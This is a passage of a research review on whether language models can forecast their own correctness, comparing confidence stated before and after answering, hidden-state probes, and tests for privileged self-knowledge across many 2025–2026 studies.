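| Semantic entropy | Token-level and semantic similarity | Semantic clustering | Semantical | After several answers |
| Semantic entropy probes | Semantic similarity | Outside its scope | Representational | Before or after |
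| P(IK) | Token-level | Outside its scope | Representational | Before the answer |

Liang and colleagues say that their levels map onto Shorinwa and colleagues' classes, with token-level methods at the distributional level and semantic-similarity methods at the semantical level. The last two rows don't fit this mapping because Shorinwa and colleagues classify P(IK) and semantic entropy probes by what they estimate, while Liang and colleagues classify them by the information they use.

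Liang and colleagues place most forecasts from hidden states at their representational level, alongside probes applied to the finished answer. One method at this level uses only the prompt, and another trains separate probes on the prompt and the response and combines them. Their notation includes the token position, so it could distinguish probes on the prompt from probes on the answer, but they sort these methods by layer instead. They report that 34 of the 41 methods at this level estimate something defined at a later level, usually whether the answer's meaning is correct. Training a probe on such labels doesn't make it a post-answer method, since P(IK) was also trained on graded answers but predicts success before the model answers.

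The survey also lists "underspecification" as something a method can try to detect, and defines it as a property of the question alone. It covers questions that are ambiguous, unfamiliar or impossible to answer from the information given. Only 3 of the 159 papers in the survey address it. Detecting such questions differs from predicting success, because a clear question with a known answer can still be too hard for a particular model.

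*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx et al., 2024), a survey of machine learning in general, comes closer to the before/after distinction. It classifies systems that can decline to make a prediction, using the term "rejector" for the part that decides whether to decline. A separated rejector screens each input before the predictor receives it, a dependent rejector uses the predictor's output, and an integrated rejector is part of the predictor.

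The small assessor that Zhou and colleagues built to screen data-wrangling tasks is a separated rejector. A system that discards answers with a low P(True) uses a dependent rejector. When Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o an extra option to abstain, GPT-4o acted as an integrated rejector because the same model chose between answering and declining.

P(IK) and Internal Confidence don't fit neatly into any of the three categories. They can stop the model before it answers, as a separated rejector does, but they depend on the model's hidden states. The model therefore has to process every question, including those it then declines to answer.

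## Does producing an answer improve the estimate?

An estimate made after the model answers can be better than a forecast made before, for two reasons. If the model samples its answers, the later estimate can take into account the one it produced on this run. Even with greedy decoding, the answer reflects computation that happens after the forecast, which for a 500-token solution means about 500 more passes through the model.

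If a model is fairly consistent, resolving the randomness in its sampling can improve a forecast of its success only slightly. Suppose it gets half of its questions right on 95% of runs and the other half right on 5%. A forecaster who knew which half each question belonged to would have a Brier score of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 0.5. Seeing the sampled answer could lower that forecaster's score by at most 0.0475. The rest of the improvement, from 0.25 to 0.0475, comes from using computation to work out which half a question belongs to.

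Seeing the answer can't make the best possible estimate worse, but a real model may overrate a fluent wrong answer it has just written, so only experiments can show whether producing an answer improves the model's estimate.

### Confidence stated before and after answering

Sahil Kale's *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (July 2026) compared confidence before and after answering in two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Without solving the problem, each model first stated the percentage chance that it would solve it. It then answered in a separate request at temperature 0, and finally stated the probability that its answer was correct. Nine datasets covered factual recall, logic and mathematics. Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total.

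Kale calls the first number a "feeling of knowing" and the second a "judgement of learning". The second name is misleading, because in psychology a judgment of learning is a forecast, usually made while studying, of whether one will remember the material later. Kale's second number is about an answer already given.

| Model | Domain | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
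| GPT-5.4 | Facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Five open models, average | Facts | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Five open models, average | Logic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
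| Five open models, average | Mathematics | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Across the seven models and three domains, AUROC was higher after answering in 20 of 21 cases. The exception was Claude on logic, where it was higher before answering. Claude's calibration on facts was also very slightly better before answering. Apart from Claude's larger gain on mathematics, the gains in AUROC were between 0.01 and 0.08. This is about the size of the uncertainty for a single model, so the consistency of the gains is better evidence than any one result.

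Kale concludes that mathematics benefits most, but this conclusion depends heavily on Claude's results. Among the open models, mathematics had the smallest gain in AUROC and facts had the largest.

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) adds Brier scores and tests in Marathi, an Indian language. It isn't an independent check of the English results, because 22 of its 24 ECE and AUROC figures for the two closed models match the July paper's after rounding, even though the two papers list different datasets. The two that differ are both ECEs on logic, and the important one is Claude's. It improved from 0.34 to 0.27 after answering in the July paper, but worsened from 0.34 to 0.47 in the October paper. The October figure is probably right, because Claude's Brier score on the same questions also rose, from 0.316 to 0.456. If so, answering made Claude worse at both calibration and ranking on logic puzzles.

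The October experiments also limited replies to 450 tokens, which may have cut off some long solutions before they reached an answer. An unfinished solution is an obvious sign of failure that isn't available before Claude answers, so the limit could account for some of Claude's gain on mathematics.

Translating the questions into Marathi changed the ECE by at most 0.051. The models did much worse on 201 new questions that native speakers wrote about local events in Marathi news:

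| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.521 | 0.579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.378 | 0.255 | 0.558 | 0.616 |

On English trivia, answering had hardly changed either model's ECE. On the local questions, it cut the ECE by about a third but raised the AUROC by only about 0.06. Trying to answer seems to have corrected overall confidence on an unfamiliar subject but did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Kale notes that the local questions differ from the translated ones in other ways, so unfamiliarity may not be the whole cause.

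Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers by type of error. The model's confidence generally fell after it answered, but often not by enough. For answers containing invented facts, average confidence fell only from 0.84 to 0.76. The size of the fall did not reliably distinguish between types of error.

### Hidden states before and after answering

Stated confidence may miss information that the hidden states contain, so Kale also trained linear probes on the five open models at both moments. The best probes had higher AUROCs than stated confidence, by 0.05 to 0.15, and the later probes were still better than the earlier ones. Kale then tried to give the earlier estimate some of the later one's advantage:

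1. Train a probe on hidden states from after the answer to predict whether the answer is right.
2. Use this probe to score the answers to the training questions.
3. Train a second predictor to reproduce those scores from the hidden states before the answer.

A new question requires only the second predictor, so the model doesn't have to answer it first. Kale calls this future confidence distillation. The AUROCs below come from the main experiment, and the ECEs come from a smaller one with 600 training questions per domain.

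| Domain | Measure | Ordinary probe before | Distilled predictor before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | AUROC | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | AUROC | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | AUROC | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |
| Facts | ECE | 0.156 | 0.121 | 0.104 |
| Logic | ECE | 0.231 | 0.183 | 0.153 |
| Mathematics | ECE | 0.275 | 0.250 | 0.224 |

Going by these averages, the distilled predictor closes between 53% and 72% of the gap in AUROC. (Kale reports 66% for facts, 59% for logic and 32% for mathematics, perhaps because those figures average each model's percentage separately.)

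The distilled predictor has the same input as the ordinary early probe, so its gain can't come from the answer. The information must already have been in the hidden state, but the ordinary probe didn't extract it. One likely reason is that a probability is a less noisy training target than a label of right or wrong. More than half of the apparent benefit of waiting therefore came from a weakness in how the early probe was trained. CoCA's results support this, since it ranked questions about as well before answering as a model trained with RLCR did afterward.

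Kale also reports that with 25 training examples, the distilled predictor beat an ordinary early probe trained on 25 graded answers. The comparison favors the distilled predictor, because the probe that supplied its training scores was trained on the full training set. With 500 examples, the distilled predictor was also better calibrated on new datasets from the same domain, with an average ECE of 0.27 compared with 0.31. It had no consistent advantage when moved to a different domain, such as from facts to mathematics.

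Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, made a similar comparison with Qwen 3.5 4B, a small open model, on two sets of medical exam questions (MedQA and MedMCQA) and the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Hard. The model answered either directly or after reasoning at length. The researchers trained probes on the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer, and a separate classifier on the question's text. The table gives AUROCs for the original model and for a version fine-tuned to predict its own correctness.

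| Dataset and mode | Question text | Original, before | Original, after | Fine-tuned, before | Fine-tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, direct | 0.540 | 0.594 | 0.716 | 0.639 | 0.840 |
| MedQA, reasoning | 0.539 | 0.572 | 0.812 | 0.610 | 0.818 |
| MedMCQA, direct | 0.573 | 0.611 | 0.680 | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| MedMCQA, reasoning | 0.574 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.659 | 0.746 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, direct | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.762 | 0.914 |
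| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning | 0.805 | 0.828 | 0.852 | 0.855 | 0.928 |

In the original model, estimating success after the answer instead of before it raised the AUROC by 0.12 to 0.24 on MedQA but by only about 0.02 on BIG-Bench Hard. Much of this difference comes from how well the question's text alone predicts success. BIG-Bench Hard mixes 16 kinds of task, some much harder than others, so a classifier can predict success quite well by recognising the task. Medical exam questions look alike whether or not the model knows the relevant fact, so seeing the answer helps more.

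Fine-tuning complicates this explanation. It raised the AUROC before answering by less than 0.05 in every row, but raised the AUROC after answering by as much as 0.16. On BIG-Bench Hard with direct answers, the advantage of probing after the answer grew from 0.02 to 0.15. The answer's hidden state could evidently carry much more information about errors than the original probe had detected. Alkiek and colleagues also tested fine-tuned Qwen models of four sizes, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the later probe was better for every size on every dataset.

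These answers were sampled at temperature 0.6, so some of the gain may come from randomness. Kale's models still showed a gain at temperature 0, which can only have come from computation. Reading the response also helps an outside predictor. The AUROC of Xiao and colleagues' generalized correctness model rose from 0.78 with the question alone to 0.89 with both question and response.

### Overconfidence after answering

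The strongest evidence against waiting until after answering to make the estimate concerns calibration. In *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and chatbots to predict how well they would do on tasks such as trivia and identifying drawings, then to estimate how well they had done. Both groups were overconfident at first. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, only the people adjusted their estimates afterward. Someone who predicted 18 correct answers and got 15 would typically then estimate about 16.

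*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that the confidence of Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. A model's confidence also changed when it played an expert or a layperson, although its accuracy did not. The study proposes asking for confidence without an answer to improve calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports that both of these studies found many models more overconfident after answering than before.

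An estimate of a total score can reveal overconfidence but not whether a model knows which answers are wrong. Barkan and colleagues measured both in three experiments on programming.

In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting any. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, although most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable models tended to give better estimates in the Claude family, but not in the other two.

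The second experiment tested whether experience helps. Each model received nine work contracts in a row, and for each one it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for a wrong one. The model then learned the outcome, and all earlier contracts stayed in its context. Half of the tasks were ones every model had solved earlier, and half were ones every model had failed. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only those the model could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

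Over 512 such sequences, GPT-4.1 remained highly overconfident and roughly broke even. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious in general without getting better at predicting which tasks it could do. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, so the poor results came mainly from estimates that were too high.

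The third experiment compares earlier and later estimates. Ten models, counting different reasoning settings separately, worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in software repositories. A model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file. It estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its work.

Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC at the end than at the first step: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose in the early steps because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, but it then fell below its starting level as their confidence on tasks they failed kept rising slowly. Several of them distinguished their successes from their failures noticeably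 better when asked to reflect on their work after submitting it.

The first estimate in this experiment came after one tool call, so it was not based purely on the question. But one call out of dozens reveals little about the final result, so the experiment is still evidence against the view that doing the work improves the estimate. An agent can accumulate signs of progress, such as edits made and commands that ran, whether or not its solution will pass the final tests.

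Answering can also improve ranking while making calibration worse. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models for their confidence before and after answering 100 reasoning questions. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.661 | 0.762 | 0.158 | 0.171 |
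| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.165 | 0.298 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.818 | 0.737 | 0.465 | 0.528 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.534 | 0.655 | 0.466 | 0.518 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.764 | 0.873 | 0.495 | 0.408 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.751 | 0.829 | 0.369 | 0.455 |

The AUROC rose in five of these six models, but the ECE got worse in five of them. The ECE improved in the three models not shown. With only 100 questions, the smaller differences may be noise. The models could also see their first score when they gave the second, which may have kept the two scores closer together.

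Whether such a change helps depends on the user. Someone with a few hundred graded answers can recalibrate the scores, so they will want the better ranking. A user who takes a stated 90% at face value may be better off with the earlier estimate.

### Partway through the reasoning

Reasoning models work toward an answer in several steps, so researchers can also test how an estimate develops along the way. These models often reach an answer, then express doubt and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another model extract and grade the answer in each segment. They then trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether each answer was right.

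For an 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH dataset, the probe at the end of a stretch had an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.03. To find out how early this information appears, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from earlier paragraphs of the stretch:

| Position in the stretch | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 95% | 74% |
| Best | 79% |

Accuracy rose mostly in the first and last tenths of the reasoning. The expected calibration error (ECE) reached its minimum of 0.03 about 60% of the way through, while the Brier score kept improving until the end. The average level of confidence was already about right by then, so the later reasoning improved the estimate by separating right answers from wrong ones. However, not all of these estimates precede an answer, because the model may have already proposed one and be doing little more than checking it in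 the later reasoning.

When the model stopped reasoning as soon as the probe's score for an intermediate answer passed a threshold, it generated up to 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, took more care to exclude text that already contained an answer. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times on every token, and synthetic logic puzzles with the answers True, False or Unknown. In an earlier version of the test, the probe's input was everything before the line labelled "FINAL ANSWER". An audit found that 56% of the responses had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe's predictions could have been based on an answer already in the text.

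In the new test, the probe read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only in responses that had not yet stated an answer. It had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. Much of the probe's performance could have come from recognising hard puzzles, so Kirin repeated the test on 1,164 new puzzles and compared the probe with token probabilities combined with simple puzzle features, such as proof length. This combination had an AUROC of 0.681, about the same as the probe's 0.683.

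Two further comparisons isolate what the first 48 tokens add. Including the hidden state at the end of the prompt raised the baseline to 0.709, and adding the hidden states from the first 48 tokens raised it to 0.758 (95% confidence interval for the second gain, 0.008 to 0.089). Kirin also compared right and wrong responses to the same puzzle, sampled at temperature 0.7. The probe scored the right response higher in 74% of 73 pairs, whereas a forecast from the question alone would pick the right one half the time.

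This is direct evidence that even the start of an answer contains information the question doesn't, but it comes from one model on one kind of puzzle. The probe picked the right response in 53% of pairs on GSM8K, and in 57% on the logic puzzles with a sibling model, neither of which is distinguishable from chance. A simple word-frequency classifier reading the same 48 tokens did as well as the original probe, at 75%, so the information was also available in the text itself. Both may mainly have been detecting how quickly a response reached its answer, since the probe was right on 76% of pairs in which the wrong response got there first, but on only 52% of the others, which is close to chance.

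### Using both estimates

A system doesn't have to choose between the two moments. HARISSA, the method that Alkiek and colleagues built on their probes, tries several ways of answering in order of cost. Before each one except the last, it skips that option if the forecast of success is too low. After each answer, it accepts the answer if the post-answer score is high enough and otherwise moves on to the next option. If the final answer also has a low score, the system can pass the question to a person. The developers choose the thresholds for skipping and accepting to minimise

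P(wrong answer) + λ × average time + μ × P(passed to a person)

where λ is the cost of a second of waiting and μ the cost of involving a person, both measured in wrong answers.

The estimates were removed one at a time from a system with four sizes of Qwen to see what each contributes. The system answered every question without passing any to a person.

| Version | MedQA | MedMCQA | BIG-Bench Hard |
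|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimates | 81.8% in 11.6 s | 60.2% in 7.1 s | 91.3% in 8.1 s |
| No forecast before answering | 75.5% in 13.3 s | 58.1% in 8.0 s | 89.1% in 11.8 s |
| No check after answering | 77.3% in 10.1 s | 59.3% in 7.2 s | 88.4% in 7.8 s |

Removing the forecast made the system slower and less accurate on all three datasets, because it had to generate an answer with the smallest model every time. Removing the check also reduced accuracy. On MedMCQA, however, using the 4-billion-parameter model for every question gave 63.1% accuracy in 7.8 seconds, so the full system gained little there.

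In a second setting, a single 4-billion-parameter model chose between answering directly and reasoning first. The best threshold for the forecast was zero on every dataset, so the system never used it. Direct answers took little compute compared with reasoning, and the forecast was too weak on medical questions to justify skipping the direct answer. Using only the post-answer check, the system reached 85.7% accuracy on MedQA in 33 seconds per question, close to the 86.2% it reached in 81 seconds when the model always reasoned. Passing the 8.7% of questions with the lowest scores to a person then reduced wrong answers from 14.3% to 9.7% of all questions.

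Cao and colleagues used both estimates to decide when Claude Sonnet 4.6 should try a question again. The model states its confidence, answers, and states its confidence again. A small classifier, fitted to 100 separate questions, uses the two numbers to determine whether to accept the answer or make another attempt, up to four in total. On a new attempt, the model can use its earlier answers and its stated reasons for doubting them, but not its earlier reasoning, which might lead it to repeat a mistake. If there are several attempts, the best one is chosen in a separate request.

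Deciding when to retry raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% on 1,859 questions from three benchmarks of science, programming and visual reasoning, and raised the average cost from $0.29 to $0.78 per question. Always making four attempts and having a model choose among them was less accurate, at 53.7%, and cost more, at $1.42.

The evidence that the system needs both numbers is weaker. In a test on 100 questions, it got 47% right with both, 45% without the confidence stated before answering and 42% without the confidence stated afterward. The 95% confidence intervals are about 20 points wide, so these differences could be due to chance. The classifier that combined the two numbers usually had a slightly higher AUROC than either number alone, but Cao and colleagues had picked it from 134 candidates using the same 100 questions, which biases the comparison in its favor.

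A model's post-answer confidence barely changed when it attempted the same question several times. The median standard deviation was 0.048 within a question, compared with 0.270 across questions. The attempts did differ in quality, since choosing a correct one whenever it existed would have raised accuracy to 62.2%. Like the stated confidence that Kim and Kang studied in much smaller models, this score mostly reflected the question rather than the particular attempt, even though the model gave it after answering. Cao and colleagues therefore use the score to decide which questions deserve another attempt, and leave it out of the request that chooses the final answer.

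## Does a model know more about its own correctness than another model can?

If a model's confidence mostly reflects the question, as Cao and colleagues found, another model given the same question might predict the first model's correctness equally well. A model has privileged access to its own correctness only if a predictor that uses the model's internal state outperforms every predictor that doesn't. Experiments can test only a few predictors of the second kind, so outperforming them never proves privileged access. If even one of them does equally well, that is strong evidence against privileged access, although a better way of reading the model's internal state might still outperform it.

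In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) also take computation into account. They say a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. By this definition, a patient who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer isn't introspecting, because anyone else could read it too. In their experiment, four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models that saw the same sentence.

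Researchers can use the same comparison to test whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does. They can ask the model for its confidence, which tests what it can report, or train a probe on its hidden state, which tests what information that state contains.

### How much the question gives away

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that most studies predicting success from hidden states don't control for the difficulty of the problem. A probe can then do well just by recognising hard questions.

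Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a classifier can predict from the question alone whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. They trained the classifier on question embeddings from sBERT, a text-embedding model with only 22.7 million parameters, and called its score the approximate question-side effect (AQE). They assume that these embeddings capture little more than a question's topic and type, because sBERT contains little factual knowledge. They then trained a second classifier on Llama's own hidden state, taken just as its answer begins, and subtracted the AQE from this second classifier's score to estimate what the hidden state contributes.

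The table gives AUROCs for four datasets. ParaRel contains questions about simple facts, Mintaka contains trivia questions, and Explain contains prompts to explain a named subject. The changed versions remove question types that are easy to guess, test the classifiers on subjects absent from their training data, or both.

| Dataset | Question embedding | Llama's hidden state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
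| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, fewer types and new subjects | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.11 |
| HotpotQA | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.12 |
| HotpotQA, fewer types | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.18 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.07 |

(The paper also gives 0.701 for the HotpotQA embedding, and prints a difference of 0.085 for Mintaka that doesn't match its own AUROCs.)

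On the original datasets, the embedding alone gives 56% to 84% of the improvement over guessing that the hidden state gives. Some of that improvement comes from flaws in the data. For example, ParaRel accepts only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A classifier can therefore do well by predicting failure on every question about someone's field of work. It can also use the question type, since Llama got 73% of Mintaka's yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of the numerical ones.

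The remainder may not be privileged, because sBERT is a weak comparison. It has too little factual knowledge to estimate how obscure a fact is, whereas a larger outside model could. The AQE can also include information specific to Llama, because the classifier learns from Llama's graded answers and can pick up the topics on which Llama in particular is weak. The measure therefore shows how much Llama's hidden state adds to what a small model can get from the question's text, but it doesn't separate information specific to Llama from information that all large models have.

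Seo and colleagues also tried a simpler signal, telling Llama to answer in one word and averaging the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. On ParaRel's original questions, this average was a much worse predictor than the hidden state (0.692), but on new subjects it was slightly better (0.731). A single number can hold little information about a question's topic, so a classifier that uses it can learn fewer shortcuts. However, another model's one-word confidence might have predicted Llama's success equally well.

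### Confidence that models share

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) compared the confidence of 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper defines "individuated metacognition" as a model's ability to judge, without attempting a question, whether it in particular can answer it. The judgement must go beyond what a signal shared by all models would explain. Moran and Whiting asked each model to say yes or no to whether it could answer questions from six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific code.

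Two models can give different replies even if they rank the questions identically. Suppose both give each question the same difficulty rating from 1 to 10, but one says yes to anything below 7 and the other only to anything below 4. They will disagree on every question rated 4, 5 or 6, where only the first says yes. Moran and Whiting used a statistical method that treats each reply as the result of applying a cut-off to a hidden scale, and estimated how closely the models' scales agree. On SQuAD, a set of factual questions from which they had removed the supporting passages, one common scale explained about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models differed mainly in their cut-offs. The results for mathematics and code were less clear, partly because the data violated the method's assumptions.

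A shared scale is appropriate if the models find the same questions hard, and they largely did. One scale explained about 68% of the variation in their results on SQuAD. But the confidence and performance scales matched mostly on questions that nearly all the models got right or nearly all got wrong. Their correlation was 0.59 across all questions and 0.23 on those that some models got right and others got wrong.

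Moran and Whiting then tested whether the more confident of two models is more likely to be right. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if differences in confidence always match differences in performance and 0 if the two are unrelated. The average tau over pairs of models was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH.

Even these small values can arise without any knowledge of particular questions. A model that always predicts that it will fail, and always does, would appear to have self-knowledge when compared with a better model. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH. There it came from pairs of a reasoning model and an ordinary one, with a median tau of 0.129. The reasoning models had often solved the problem before predicting whether they could, so their predictions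 were in effect estimates made after answering.

In a further test, they asked one or two models per benchmark for the same judgement 20 times and used the share of yes replies to predict success. The average judgement of all the models predicted success better in six of seven cases. For GPT-4o on MATH, for example, the AUROC was 0.742 for the average and 0.630 for GPT-4o itself. But averaging over many models removes noise, and the average includes the model's own reply, so it could be more accurate even if each model knew something about itself that the others didn't. A better test would be whether adding a model's own confidence improves a prediction that already uses the other models' confidence.

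Stated confidence contains some information about individual facts. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined questions about obscure subjects, where confidence was unrelated to how well known the subject was. Models were slightly more confident about facts they had answered correctly before, but this explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence. Other models may have known the same facts, so this result doesn't show that a model knows more about its own correctness than another model can.

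### Testing models where they disagree

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that these comparisons may hide privileged access, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The paper also proposes a way around this problem.

Each probe was trained on a target model's graded answers to predict whether the target's greedy answer would be right. One probe used the target's own hidden state at the last token of the question, and the others used the hidden states of different models given the same question. The main targets were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a further test added the larger Qwen3-32B. Three datasets tested factual knowledge (TriviaQA, Mintaka, and HotpotQA without its supporting paragraphs), and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems).

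On the full test sets, the target model's own hidden state gave no reliable advantage in predicting its correctness. Gemma's own probe was slightly ahead on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness. This suggests that Gemma's lead comes from representing questions better in general rather than from extra information about its own correctness.

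Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. This overlap can hide privileged access. If Llama's hidden state contains information only about whether Llama will succeed, it still predicts Qwen's success most of the time. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested their existing probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table shows the AUROC of the target's own probe minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers.

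| Target | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On disagreements, every model's own probe had a statistically significant advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but only Llama's did on Mintaka and none did on MATH. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of their own correctness on factual questions but not on mathematics. Whether a model can recall a fact depends on what that model learned, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect.

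The reported advantage on facts is about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score, not 5 points of AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a gain of 0.034 closes 6.8% of that gap, so the gap is 0.50. The outside probe's AUROC was therefore about 0.50, and that of Gemma's own probe was about 0.53. The same calculation for the three smaller models puts their own probes between about 0.50 and 0.57 on factual disagreements, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 on the full test sets. A probe on a model's own hidden state is thus only slightly better than guessing on the questions meant to reveal the model's privileged knowledge.

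### A signal that points the wrong way

The restriction to disagreements also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. When exactly one of two models is right, any score that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's failure. A score with an AUROC of 0.52 for Llama's success on these questions must therefore have an AUROC of 0.48 for Qwen's.

Suppose each model's hidden state contains a weak signal of its own success, with an AUROC of 0.52 on questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. Llama and Qwen usually succeed together, so a probe trained on all the questions to predict Qwen's success from Llama's state associates signs of Llama's success with Qwen's. On the questions where only one succeeds, Llama's success means Qwen's failure, so this probe's AUROC is 0.48. The probe on Qwen's own state scores 0.04 higher, although it is only 0.02 better than guessing.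 If Qwen's state contained no signal of its own success, its probe would still score 0.02 higher.

The reversed signal could therefore account for half of an advantage if the two models are alike, and for all of it if only the outside model has a signal of its own success. The advantages measured on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, between 0.015 and 0.034, are small enough for this to matter. On HotpotQA, Gemma's own probe had an AUROC of about 0.50 and the best outside probe about 0.48, so most of the difference may come from the outside probe scoring below chance. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, both probes were above chance, at about 0.57 and 0.56, so the outside probe must have detected something besides the reversed signal, though that signal may still have lowered its score.

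Ashuach and colleagues guard against a related problem by not retraining the probes on disagreements, where an outside probe could learn to reverse the other model's signal. They got similar results with small neural networks in place of linear probes, so the advantage doesn't depend on the probes being linear. They also argue that disagreements aren't just harder questions, because harder questions would hurt all probes equally, and the outside probes got worse by more. But a reversed signal would also hurt the outside probes more, so this check doesn't rule out a reversed signal.

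The lack of an advantage in mathematics doesn't rule out a reversed signal either. A reversed signal can arise only if the outside model's hidden state contains information about whether that model will succeed, beyond what can be inferred from the question. If hidden states contain no such information for mathematics, there would be no signal to reverse. For the same reason, the advantage on facts is evidence that at least some models' hidden states contain information specific to them, but it doesn't show how much, or that every model's hidden state contains it.

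The results by layer do little more to explain the advantage on facts. It was near zero in the early layers and became reliable from about the tenth to fifteenth layer, which fits the idea that models retrieve facts there. But a reversed signal would grow at the same depth, because the outside model also retrieves its facts there.

A more direct test would give one probe the hidden states of both models and measure how much worse it performs without the target model's. It could use all the questions, so the test's design wouldn't reverse either model's signal.

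### Predicting behaviour and predicting correctness

Models seem to have a small advantage in explaining their own behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make yes-or-no decisions and explain them. One task was to decide whether a patient had heart disease. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess what the first would decide about a similar case, such as a patient who differed only in age. It did this with and without the explanation, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The benefit of an explanation is

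(accuracy with it − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

which is the net share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the benefit is 30%. Across the 18 models, it ranged from 11% to 37%.

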